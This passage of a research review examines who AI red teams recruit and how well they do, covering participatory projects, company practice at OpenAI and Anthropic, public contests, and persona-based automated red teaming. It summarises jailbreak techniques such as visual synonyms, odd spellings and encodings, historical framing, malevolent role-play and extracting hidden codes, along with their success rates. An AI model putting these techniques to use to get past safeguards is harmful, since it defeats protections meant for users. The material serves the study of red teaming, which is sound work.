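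The contest's second round gives a little evidence on whether the full university programme was necessary. Its organisers recruited in sub-Saharan Africa, where 83 of the 111 participants lived. They held events and information sessions, but participants volunteered and had no lecturers supervising them. Aroyo and Smith-Loud described the cat's eye as an example from this round as early as May 2024. It may be the same incident that Rastogi and colleagues recount, since the projects shared staff. If it did come from the contest, local people noticed it without the full university programme.

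The programme may have mattered more for language. Only 127 of the second round's 3,716 prompts (about 3%) used African languages, although the organisers had set a special challenge for prompts in those languages.

The second round also raises a doubt about the comparison with PLACES. Quaye and colleagues counted 1,518 examples in the first round, so the 3,025 that Rastogi and colleagues used must include later ones. If these came from the second round, many of the supposedly non-local contestants were African.

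A newer contest shows that organisers can collect many tests in African languages through an open call. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026) reports that GSMA, a trade body for mobile phone operators, and the data-science platform Zindi invited people across Africa to attack language models in eight of these languages. According to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attacks, from which the organisers produced 4,216 verified tests. But the organisers recruited African data scientists, so the contest can't show whether outsiders with dictionaries and some coaching would have found the same failures.

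Researchers would need four groups to separate the effect of being local from the effect of the programme. Half the participants could be Ghanaian students and half students elsewhere. Within each half, some would get the whole programme and others only the contest's brief instructions. The outsiders on the programme would need time to read about Ghana, because drawing on their own lives would lead them to other failures. Everyone would test the same models and submit the same number of prompts, and judges who didn't know who had written each prompt would count the distinct failures.

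If Ghanaians found more failures in Ghanaian material under both sets of instructions, that would be a good reason to recruit them. If coached outsiders did as well as coached Ghanaians, an organisation could coach outsiders instead. The coaching might also work only for Ghanaians, because only they have the relevant memories to draw on, in which case an organisation would need to both recruit and coach them.

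### Turning prejudice into test scenarios

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) focused on a stereotype about the participants' own group, whereas the students in PLACES could look for any kind of failure. In South Korea, *jibangdae* is a derogatory word for universities outside the Seoul area, whose graduates many people regard as less able. The researchers, most of them at the Korean university KAIST, recruited 20 students and graduates of these universities. Each had up to 45 minutes to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to express the prejudice.

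Participants made 82 attempts. They judged 52 of them successful and 16 unsuccessful, and couldn't decide about the other 14.

Many participants based their scenarios on things they had experienced or feared, including job interviews, family meals and blind dates. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities, and wrote a scene about such a parent. When a reply hurt in a familiar way, participants asked more about that point. The researchers had given everyone general templates for red teaming, and most people kept them open throughout, so they drew on experience more for content than for technique.

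Some of the problems participants found were subtle, such as a chatbot treating discrimination as a fact of life and advising people to overcome it by their own efforts. Participants also objected when it failed to challenge a biased remark, an objection that out-group raters in STAR made more often than in-group raters. In 17 cases, the chatbot added a prejudice that the participant had not mentioned, which is better evidence of a flaw than insulting lines it wrote for a character at the user's request.

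One participant said that people who have not experienced the stereotype "can't ask deeper questions". That may be true, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether outsiders would have asked different questions or found fewer failures.

Participants also judged their own success, which makes the figure of 52 hard to interpret. People tend to be stricter about attacks on their own side. In an experiment in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025), believers and nonbelievers in climate change read abusive comments about one side or the other. They flagged 56.5% of the abuse aimed at their own side and 48.6% of equivalent abuse aimed at the other. Special knowledge can't easily explain this gap, because the comments were equivalent and both sides showed the same bias. But some of Kim and colleagues' participants may have been too lenient,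 because they made themselves classify hurtful statistics as safe when they thought their feelings shouldn't count.

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) studied a different task, but its method shows how researchers could test for special knowledge. In-group and out-group readers labelled the emotions in the same posts, and their labels were compared with those of the people who wrote the posts. The in-group readers were more accurate. A similar test of red teamers would give outsiders the same 45 minutes and templates, then have independent judges rate all the conversations. The judges would first have to agree on what counts as prejudice, since no author can supply the right answer.

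### The cost of being recruited for one's identity

Participants in the Korean study filled in psychological questionnaires before and after the task. Their distress rose sharply, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of about 1.08, meaning the average rise was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes. Researchers usually call an effect above 0.8 large. Negative emotions rose almost as much (d about 1.0), and participants became more conscious of the stigma against their group (d about 0.71).

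Their regard for their own group also fell (d about 0.47), though the fall was only just statistically significant. The clearest falls were in how well they thought other people regarded the group and how worthy they felt as members of it. Neither their private opinion of the group nor their personal self-esteem changed significantly, but a study of 20 people could easily miss a modest change.

Interviews help explain the fall. Several participants took the chatbot's replies as evidence of what other Koreans secretly think, because it had learned from so many people's writing. One said, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me." Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well.

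Successful attacks could be painful for participants, because they meant that the chatbot had insulted them convincingly. Some felt relieved when it refused. One participant, whose attempts all failed, still felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to get the chatbot to agree that *jibangdae* students are inferior.

Without a comparison group, it isn't clear how much of the distress came from seeing one's own group attacked, since anyone who spends 45 minutes drawing out insults may feel worse afterwards. If outsiders doing the same task became just as distressed, that would be a reason to protect all red teamers, not an objection to matching in particular. The researchers also did not follow up with participants, so the distress may have passed within an hour or lasted for weeks.

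PLACES provides a rougher sign of the strain on red teamers over a longer period. The organisers planned for 12 weeks of work and paid for a counsellor in Punjab, whom about 39% of the students there used. Rastogi and colleagues take this as evidence that such support is important. But they don't report why the students went, and some may have gone about exams or family problems, so the figure doesn't show that the images harmed 39% of them. It also doesn't show whether tests about their own culture upset students more than other violent or sexual images did.

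Employers can also assign distressing work to a group without expecting its members to have any special insight. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. One of the two women among them said that managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, after men complained that it affected their health and sex lives. Managers regarded women as more stable and less likely to quit. This is mainly one person's account of one company, but it shows how an employer can use a group's supposed resilience to justify giving its members distressing work. Most of the companies in the study offered no formal psychological support.

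### Pride, control and protection

Most of Kim and colleagues' participants nevertheless viewed the experience positively and were willing to do it again. Fourteen of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short. Participants took pride in finding ways to expose the chatbot's prejudice, and several said they would trust AI less readily in future. Many saw themselves as protecting other members of their group. They had rarely been able to talk openly about this prejudice before, but here the researchers treated their knowledge of it as expertise.

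This sense of agency is a real benefit, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for distress. The researchers measured distress before and after the task, whereas they learned about agency from interviews they conducted themselves soon afterwards. The participants had also volunteered after reading a warning about offensive content, so they were probably keener than most people. The questionnaires did measure positive emotions, which stayed about the same.

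The volunteers also had much more protection than the Chinese red teamers described having. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for signs of distress, and anyone could stop early with full pay. After the task, participants did a guided breathing exercise, an interview and a debriefing that explained why discomfort was normal. They could ask for free counselling during the following week, and none reported lasting distress. Because everyone got all the safeguards, the study can't show which ones helped.

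*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) recommends presenting red teaming as part of a mission to protect users, helping red teamers step out of their roles after a session, and giving them more secure employment. A sense of mission helped some of the Korean participants concentrate. Kim and colleagues suggest counting a chatbot's good replies as achievements, so that people can succeed without being insulted. This would also give developers examples of better answers.

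Screening protects people, but it can exclude some of those with the most relevant experience. Kim and colleagues turned away seven applicants whose answers showed signs of trauma and gave them information about counselling. This precaution was sensible, but it means the study measured distress only among people the researchers considered fit to take part. A company that recruits without screening could do more harm.

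## How AI companies choose their external red teamers

Research projects recruited the Ghanaian students and the Korean graduates. When a company tests its own model before release, its staff choose which outsiders to invite, usually starting from the dangers they already have in mind.

### How OpenAI recruits

OpenAI has used outside testers since 2022, when it was preparing its image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company picks them. Staff begin with threat modelling, which means working out what could go wrong, who might cause it and whom it would hurt. They consider early test results, past trouble with similar models and expected uses. They then decide which subjects need testing and look for people who know those subjects. The testers can suggest further subjects once they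 start work.

For the language model GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the risk that a model might act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to experience with misleading pictures and with bias in how pictures represent people. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the testers of its o1 models covered attempts to get around the safeguards, requests for help in planning attacks, the natural sciences and AI research. Scientists helped assess how well o1 could write instructions for biological experiments.

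Ahmad and colleagues write that the ideal team may also vary in gender, age, education, location and language. But their examples of OpenAI's actual choices all concern subject matter, and they give no figures for the make-up of any team, so it is unclear whether the company recruits by those traits or only considers them. Their account is also two years old, which makes it better evidence of how the practice developed than of what OpenAI does now.

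Testers may work on anything from an early version with no safeguards to the finished product. Testing an early version lets the company learn sooner what the model can do, but later training may make many of the findings obsolete. Testing the finished product shows how it will behave for customers, but they may already be using it by then. Testers who work on different versions are hard to compare. A doctor who finds thirty failures in an early version without safeguards has not necessarily done better than a lawyer who finds three in the finished product.

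### From a report to a fix

OpenAI asks each tester to record the prompt, the reply, the type and severity of the harm, and often the reasons for that severity rating. Staff then decide whether an existing policy covers the example and whether the reply breaks it. If no policy applies, they can write a new one or change how they want the model to behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. The company presumably has the final say, since its staff write the policies.

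Some testers' reports clearly led to changes. Testers of DALL-E 2 got sexual images past its filters with "visual synonyms", which describe something that looks like the forbidden image without naming it. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can talk, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI built safeguards and a test for this. For DALL-E 3, staff used testers' prompts to generate many similar ones, which became an automated test.

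This is better evidence that red teamers' reports lead to changes than STAR or the student project in Africa and India provides. However, OpenAI selected the examples, so they don't show what share of reports led to a change. Ahmad and colleagues also don't mention what kind of person made each discovery. They come closest with GPT-4o, whose testers had a wide range of voices and accents. OpenAI used recordings of these testers to check the model's abilities and refusals with different speakers. A written instruction could not easily have replaced the testers' own ways of speaking.

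### Anthropic's crowd of 324

In an early project, Anthropic hired general crowdworkers instead of specialists. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on chatbots of several sizes. The workers had to "make the AI behave badly" on topics of their choice. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers deliberately let the workers decide what "harmful" meant.

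About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. These figures include attacks that failed. The researchers also estimated each worker's skill and found that some were particularly effective, but those estimates don't establish what share of the successful attacks came from a few people.

Workers could produce many conversations with little variety. Anthropic paid most workers for each set of five conversations, and some saved time by reusing a template. They asked the model for an insulting term that started with a certain letter and described a certain group, then changed the letter or the group.

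Only 115 workers filled in a demographic survey, including 60 women and 54 men. Ninety-four were White, ten Black, three Asian and one Hispanic, and nobody was under 25. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not link answers to attacks to test whether demographic traits affected what people tried or how well it worked. Even with that link, one Hispanic respondent would have been too few to support conclusions about Hispanic workers in general.

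The crowd also missed some kinds of attack. The models had learned from computer code as well as ordinary text, but the researchers found no attacks that asked for malicious programs. They suggest that experts might have tried this, or that the instructions, which they had kept open to encourage creativity, could have mentioned it. Adding a sentence to the instructions would have been easy and might have filled the gap, but workers who can't read code would not have known whether the programs worked.

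The same problem arose when some workers asked the chatbot how to make a bomb or methamphetamine, because the researchers did not know whether these workers could tell a working recipe from nonsense. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowd's data, such as asking the chatbot to play a malevolent character.

Even so, Anthropic trained a program to predict which replies the crowd workers would find less harmful, then used it to train chatbots to give such replies. Larger versions of these chatbots were harder to attack. A small minority of the workers made most of the attacks, so their idea of harm probably influenced the training most.

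### Newcomers at DEF CON

Public contests can bring in people a company would never have thought to invite. The 2023 DEF CON exercise included 220 community college students and others from organisations that usually have no part in the early stages of a technology, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. They made up about a tenth of the participants.

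The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the number of conversations for each task and list the three winners by username, but do not report the newcomers' results separately. The exercise therefore showed that organisers can recruit new people, but not that those people found anything the others missed.

Participants also chose which of the 21 tasks to work on. They had 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card number, which are probably what Friedler and colleagues counted as submissions. They had only 414 about harmful answers that a model refused to give in English but gave in another language, and 191 about models that treated a minority group differently by overcorrecting. Recruiting a varied crowd does not ensure that people will work on the problems they know most about.

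OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the main conclusions of the official report. Many successful attacks looked like ordinary use, such as asking for a story or speaking with authority about a topic. People who mention their opinions may therefore get false answers that agree with them, even if they aren't trying to trick the model. This is a good reason to include testers with no security background, but a weaker reason to vary their demographic traits, because almost anyone can use a model in these ways.

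### Singapore's experts in their own cultures

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran an exercise on cultural bias. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies came from nine Asian countries to test four language models. Another 308 people took part online the following month.

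The experts helped decide what to look for, which DEF CON's contestants could not do. The organisers offered them nine kinds of bias and asked which mattered most in their countries. The Indian experts added caste, and the South Koreans added physical appearance. The Vietnamese experts said people in their country tend to look down on the young rather than the old. The final exercise had four shared categories and a fifth for biases specific to one country.

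Some of the findings depended on local knowledge. One tester asked a model to write a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and to choose their names. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one, in line with local stereotypes. A reader who didn't recognise the names would have seen a harmless story. The Thai testers told a model that an idiom for someone clever or experienced was an insult, and the model repeated the false meaning.

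Testers flagged replies they thought were biased, and annotators then accepted or rejected each flag. In the in-person exercise, annotators accepted 67% of the flags in regional languages and 49% of those in English. IMDA treats this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that other factors may have contributed. One possible factor is that IMDA-affiliated staff marked the English replies, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language. If the staff were stricter about accepting flags, the gap would appear even if the models were equally biased in every language.

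Some of the accepted flags are also doubtful. One tester told a model to name, without explanation, a Chinese city whose people are really rich, and the annotators counted the answer "Shanghai" as bias. IMDA acknowledges that a model forced to choose between two groups may simply pick the one mentioned first.

### A second exercise with clearer results

IMDA avoided disputes over marking in its next exercise, in January 2026, by asking testers to make AI applications reveal a hidden code, so nobody had to judge whether a reply was offensive. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) says that more than 80 testers from 14 countries took part. Some had worked in AI or cybersecurity, and others were academics in fields such as linguistics and sociology. They attempted the same seven challenges in English and in a regional language.

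This time IMDA calculated success rates from all attempts:

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the request in unfamiliar wording or dialect | 48% | 59% |
| Using odd spellings or encodings that filters miss | 22% | 53% |
| Appealing to authority, politeness or local custom | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46% | 47% |

The regional versions were much more vulnerable to odd spellings and encodings. But appeals to authority and custom worked less often in regional languages than in English, even though knowing a culture should help most with these appeals. At least for extracting secrets, knowing the language seems to have helped testers more than knowing the culture.

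Skill in one language also did not carry over to others. Vietnamese testers finished their easy challenges within 30 minutes, but did not get comparable results when they tried Vietnamese prompts on applications built for other languages, such as Malay. An organisation that wants to test fourteen languages probably needs experts in more than one of them.

The published rates are broken down by language and type of attack, but not by the testers' backgrounds. Every tester was scored individually on the same challenges, so the organisers could presumably compare linguists with security specialists. That would be a rare direct measurement of how much a specialism adds.

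### Why outsiders can't compare the results

A company deciding whom to recruit would like to know which kind of tester finds the most for a given amount of work. The larger exercises publish some of the figures needed:

| Exercise | People | Attempts | Claimed successes | Accepted by judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 324 | 38,961 | about 35% of attempts | only a sample judged |
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 | 6,384 | 2,702 |
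| Singapore in person, 2024 | 54 | not reported | 2,209 | 1,335 |
| Singapore online, 2024 | 308 | not reported | 3,104 | 1,887 |

(For DEF CON, each conversation counts as an attempt.)

The two Singapore groups seem to allow a comparison between invited experts and a larger online crowd. Judges accepted 60% of the experts' flags and 61% of the online participants', so the two groups were about equally good at recognising what the judges would call bias. The experts had about 25 accepted flags each, compared with about six for each online participant.

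The experts were not necessarily four times as productive, because IMDA does not report how long the online participants spent. The experts worked for half a day, while the online participants could log in whenever they liked over 12 days. If the experts' half-day was four hours and the online participants averaged one hour each, both groups found about six biased replies an hour. If the online participants also averaged four hours, the experts were four times as fast. IMDA also does not report the number of failed attempts, so a group that tried ten prompts for each success would look the same as one that tried two.

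Even a published percentage needs checking. The DEF CON slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, but 2,702 out of 6,384 is 42.3%.

Companies usually disclose less than this. The main public record of a company's red teaming is the system card, which the company publishes with a model to describe its abilities and risks. OpenAI's cards for models from DALL-E 2 to o1 include details of its outside testing. Ahmad and colleagues list what a developer might disclose: the versions tested, the subjects covered, the testers' backgrounds and selected examples that influenced decisions. Their list omits the number of testers, the hours they worked, their attempts and the reports that the company rejected.

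An outsider could learn from such a card that biologists took part and that somebody found a serious failure. To judge whether the biologists were worth recruiting, they would also need to know how long each kind of tester worked, on which version, and how many distinct failures only that kind of tester found.

Companies can publish the number of attempts. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs red-teaming contests, reported 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, or about 3.4%. NIST, the American standards agency, describes another Gray Swan contest, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and at least one attack succeeded against each of 13 models. These totals help readers judge how well the models resist attack, but not which people were good at attacking them.

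### Who defines harm inside a company

Recruits can influence a model only if people inside the company accept their idea of a problem. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate collections of attack prompts. Their professional training affected whether they treated the job as exploration or as sorting replies into categories. The researchers conclude that practitioners tend to overlook who the user is, the setting, and the kind of interaction, as well as harms that emerge only over several messages.

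Some practitioners build a new red-teaming dataset and others adapt an existing one. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare four major datasets, including Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker data. Anyone who reuses Anthropic's data without adding to it inherits its gaps, such as the lack of requests for malicious code, and a notion of harm that came largely from about 50 people. Red teamers recruited later may then spend their time improving coverage of categories they had no part in choosing.

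Singh and colleagues point out that public red-teaming events let people test finished systems but give them no direct say in systems still under development. A participant might object that a welfare chatbot shouldn't exist at all, for example, but an exercise that collects bad replies has no place to record that objection.

In interviews in China, Ren and colleagues found that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release. The interviewees' backgrounds may be one reason. They were between 20 and 35 years old, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. A team like that could easily overlook problems that affect elderly people. But the researchers recruited interviewees through social media and personal introductions, so the sample may not resemble the industry as a whole.

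Ren and colleagues put much of the blame on organisations that resist change or carry on out of habit. They also draw on earlier research by Ali and colleagues, who identified three obstacles to ethics work in companies: managers are under pressure to launch products, they prefer results they can measure, and reorganisations break up the relationships that such work depends on. Managers who prefer measurable results are especially likely to overlook cultural complaints. They can easily count leaked passwords, but may not know what to do with a report that a model drew someone waving with the wrong hand.

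Speaking up can also be risky for employees, particularly those from marginalised groups, according to the same earlier research. Someone recruited for an unusual background may therefore notice more problems but risk more by reporting them. Outside testers are safer in one respect, because the company can't fire them. But Ahmad and colleagues point out that early access to a model can give testers an advantage in their own research or business, and people who want another invitation may hesitate to criticise the company.

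These interviews help explain why a finding might stall, but they can't show how often that happens. Measuring that would require following a set of reports from the tester to the final decision, and noting who made each one and, if the company rejected it, why.

### Different risks call for different people

A company can ask how people acquire the knowledge that a particular test requires. Hardly anyone learns virology except by studying it. If one adult in 10,000 knows enough to judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a dangerous virus, a random panel of 324 people, the size of Anthropic's crowd, would have about a 3% chance of including such a person. Recruiting from a demographic group in which virologists were twice as common would raise the chance to only about 6%. The company would do much better to recruit through a university.

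For local insults, by contrast, where people live or grew up is a good guide to what they know, and a professional qualification may be a poor one. If 60% of the people in a region know a certain slur, there is an 84% chance (1 − 0.4²) that at least one of two residents chosen at random will know it. A professor of linguistics from another country may never have heard it.

Many tests require both subject expertise and knowledge of a language or country. To check medical advice in Khmer, a company needs someone who understands medicine and reads Khmer. A panel with an English-speaking doctor and a Cambodian student might miss an error that neither could recognise alone. IMDA's experts in 2024 had both academic training and knowledge of their own countries. This was sensible, but their results can't show which of the two mattered more.

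The need for specialists is also likely to grow. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models improve, people will need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is. A chemistry student might have spotted the mistakes in an early chatbot's recipe, but only an experienced chemist may be able to assess a better one. Local knowledge will still be useful, because a well-written story can still contain a stereotype, such as giving the drunk character an Indian name.

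A tester's background matters most for discovering a failure and for judging unclear cases. Once a failure is known, other people can often test for it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite work by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that language models gave speakers of African-American English less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgements than they gave speakers of standard American English. A tester who always writes in standard English would be unlikely to discover this, but now that it is known, an engineer can run the same questions through every new model in both dialects.

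A company that chooses its testers to match a list of risks has difficulty finding risks that aren't on the list. If it fears biological weapons, it will look for biologists and probably learn something useful from them. It has no similar reason to look for a Singaporean who would notice the prisoners' names, unless someone on its staff already suspects that names can be a problem. OpenAI lets outside testers add subjects, but only those it has already invited can do so. To find risks that nobody has listed, a company would have to keep some places for people it has no specific reason to choose, and give them time to test whatever they like.

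## Language models given personas as red teamers

A company that can't reserve red-team places for people it has no specific reason to choose can ask a language model to imitate them. The company gives the model a persona, which is a description of an imaginary person, and the model writes test prompts as that person might. This is probably the cheapest form of assigned perspective because it needs no recruiting, and it also means nobody has to read insults about their own group. But a persona contains only what its writer thought to include, and the rest of the imitation depends on how the model represents such people.

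### How PersonaTeaming works

*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added personas to RainbowPlus, an automated red-teaming program that starts from a list of harmful requests. In each round of RainbowPlus, a language model rewrites a request to fit a type of harm, such as incitement to discrimination, and a style of attack, such as misspelling. With the personas added, the model also rewrites the request in character as one of them.

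The researchers used two kinds of persona. Expert personas have a profession, relevant skills and usually a motive. Ordinary-user personas consist mostly of demographic details, including age, sex, race, religion, politics and wealth. The researchers wrote two of each by hand. The experts were a political strategist and a historical revisionist, and the ordinary users were a stay-at-home mother in Texas and a yoga instructor in Pittsburgh.

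The program can also generate a persona to suit the starting request. A model writes a new persona, then scores it and the current one from 0 to 1 on how well their background and skills fit the request. The program keeps the persona with the higher score.

Each version of the method ran for 200 rounds of ten rewrites, using up to 150 starting requests from the public HarmBench collection. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, answered them, and judged whether its own answers were unsafe. The researchers acknowledge that a model may be a poor judge of subjective matters such as bias against marginalised groups.

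### What the 144% gain amounts to

Assigning a persona raised the attack success rate by up to 144.1%, from about 11% without a persona to 28% with the historical revisionist, the most successful persona. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six models, including GPT-4o, all of which are now old.

The variety score in this table rises as the prompts share fewer words:

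| Persona added to RainbowPlus | Success, GPT-4o | Variety, GPT-4o | Success, six models | Variety, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 | 15% | 0.60 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 | 21% | 0.50 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 | 26% | 0.54 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 | 14% | 0.53 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 | 13% | 0.61 |
| Generated experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22% | 0.63 |
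| Generated ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 | 16% | 0.67 |

(The last column averages the scores published for each model. The paper's own averages for the four handwritten personas are higher than these scores imply.)

The expert personas account for nearly all the gain in success. Across the six models, the two handwritten ordinary users did slightly worse than no persona. The generated ordinary users did barely better, although their prompts were the most varied. The researchers recommend generated experts as the best compromise, but these added nothing on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

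A higher success rate can also come from repeating a success within a round. On GPT-4o, generated experts raised the success rate from 11% to 23%, but the share of rounds with at least one success rose only from 44% to 47%. Most of the gain therefore came from more successes per successful round, which averaged about five (10 × 0.23 / 0.47) instead of two or three. The historical revisionist had at least one success in 78% of rounds.

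### A missing viewpoint or different wording

The historical revisionist persona probably succeeded because it set requests in the past, which made them look less dangerous. RainbowPlus already had historical scenarios among its attack styles, so the persona may mainly have made the program use them more often.

The same trick appears in the stay-at-home mother's results. Deng and colleagues listed the ten terms that best distinguished her successful prompts from her unsuccessful ones. A few fit her character, such as "homemade", but six refer to history, including "1920s" and "great depression". A parent's experience with a chatbot would more plausibly involve children's medicine or school.

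The variety score counts shared words, so it can't show whether the prompts expose different failures. Two prompts that seek the same forbidden answer, one as a bedtime story and the other as an office memo, share few words but may expose a single failure mode. The score can also miss differences, because changing only the name of an ethnic group leaves a prompt almost identical but may expose a second failure mode. The researchers also compared the prompts' meanings, using numerical representations of the text, and generated personas of ordinary users again produced the most varied prompts, but this comparison doesn't measure the variety of failures the prompts caused.

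The starting list is a tighter limit, because every persona in these experiments rewrote requests that somebody had already classified as harmful, and the generator chose characters to suit those requests. A Nigerian persona could ask for a listed harm in a new way, but it would have had no chance to point out a harm missing from the list, as the students in PLACES did when they objected to a picture of a cat's eye.

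Deng and colleagues (2026) suggest that demographic details make prompts more varied and motives make them more successful. This fits the table, but the experiment didn't vary details and motives separately. The instructions also differed, asking the generator for experts who would be "particularly effective" at producing harmful variations and ordinary users who would produce "interesting" ones. A cleaner test would give the same mother persona a motive in one version and none in another.

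An earlier experiment suggests that demographic details may not be needed even for variety. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) gave four models demographic identities, random personal details, personality types or star signs, then asked open questions, such as what harm an app for renting other people's personalities might do. Each model could give its widest range of answers without a demographic identity. Random details usually produced the most variety, partly because the answers repeated them. PersonaTeaming had no such comparison, so its extra variety may come from adding any new text to the instructions.

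Personas may be more useful as prompts for human testers. In 2026, Deng and colleagues watched 11 professionals write their own personas and edit the attacks that a model produced from them. Attacks based on their own personas surprised all 11. People who edited more had more successful attacks, and those who wrote more personas had fewer, but 11 people are too few to establish either pattern. Everyone also used the personas last, after practising with two other methods. One participant said most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group.

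### How well models imitate demographic groups

Wang and colleagues had already tested whether this is generally true. They recruited 3,200 people covering 16 identities, asked some to answer as themselves and others to imitate a group they didn't belong to, and compared both sets of answers with those of models given the same identity. On the question of what life is like for a person with impaired vision, the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to the answers of people with impaired vision in 18 of 24 comparisons. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it described views "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me".

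The researchers suggest that this happens because text that names a group often comes from people outside it, while members usually write without stating their identity. They found no such effect when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic.

The models also gave less varied answers than real members of each group on nearly every measure. For instance, non-binary participants said they used different pronouns, while the models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. Increasing the randomness of GPT-4's output produced nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

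These were models from 2023, but newer ones have related problems. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared text ratings from 23 models with freely downloadable weights against those of real demographic groups. When instruction-tuned models rated offensiveness, telling them to answer as a Black person usually made their ratings less like Black raters'. Black raters found the comments more offensive than average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the persona raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women differed from the average by only 0.003, yet a female persona raised the ratings by 0.039. Larger models were better at the task overall but responded no better to personas. The human figures are rough because each text had only about six raters in total.

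In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, then checked the estimates against answers from at least 50 members of the group in question. A single estimate from a model was more accurate than one person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. For women, the model's estimate was about as accurate as polling three to five of them.

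That is a useful saving, but a poll of four people is a modest standard. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, a poll of four women will typically be off by about 24 percentage points (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 4). An average is also the wrong target for a red team, which may need the one group member in fifty who notices something the others miss. Amin and colleagues expect people to remain essential for rare or very specific groups.

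Adding personas is not an easy way to find that unusual member. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 characteristics, and had them fill in a personality questionnaire. Most models' answers were more tightly clustered than those of 2,058 real people, and going from 50 personas to 1,100 did little to narrow the gap. But the pattern depends on the task. The model with the most clustered personalities was among the most varied in moral judgements, so these results can't be used to predict how varied a model's attacks will be.

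Language models simulate people better when given richer information about real individuals. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reports that simulations built from people's own earlier answers have reached about 88% of the highest accuracy that human consistency allows, though the simulated answers still varied much less than people's. Building these simulations requires recruiting the people first, which removes much of the saving.

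### Test material from local fact-checkers

Automated red teaming can also start from what local people have already noticed. In *Anecdoctoring*, Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) collected 9,815 articles by fact-checkers in India and the United States, covering false claims in English, Hindi and Spanish. Software grouped related claims into 501 stories. For each story, a language model made a diagram of the people, places and events involved, which was then turned into a request for a misleading social media post. A researcher who knew the language and country reviewed every request.

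The false stories differed by place, even where the language was the same. When the researchers sorted all the claims into groups, most of the claims in 95% of the groups came from a single combination of country and language. Translating American test prompts into Hindi would therefore miss most of the false stories that circulate in India.

Several of the four target models complied with more than 80% of the requests in every language and country. Grouping the claims raised success by an average of 14% over individual claims, and adding the diagrams raised it another 9%. The researchers consider the 9% gain minor and value the diagrams mainly for showing human red teams which people and events a story involves. A language model judged success, and people checked 200 of its verdicts. Agreement was very high for the American material and lower for the Indian material, where one of the two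 reviewers was much stricter.

Anecdoctoring supplies local content that a persona might lack, because local fact-checkers found it, but it misses whatever they missed. They supplied only 646 claims in Spanish. The method also deliberately drops isolated claims, so it will miss a rumour that has only just begun. Because it covers only false information, it does not catch culturally inappropriate content that makes no false claim, such as a drawing of a man waving with the wrong hand.

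### How training for success narrows attacks

In PersonaTeaming and Anecdoctoring, the attacking model stays the same. Developers can also train the attacker by rewarding each attack that works. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one small model to attack and another to resist. After 12 rounds of training, the attacker's first attempt succeeded on 58% to 85% of 26 test goals, up from 4% or less, but its attacks on any one goal became 37% to 39% less varied in meaning.

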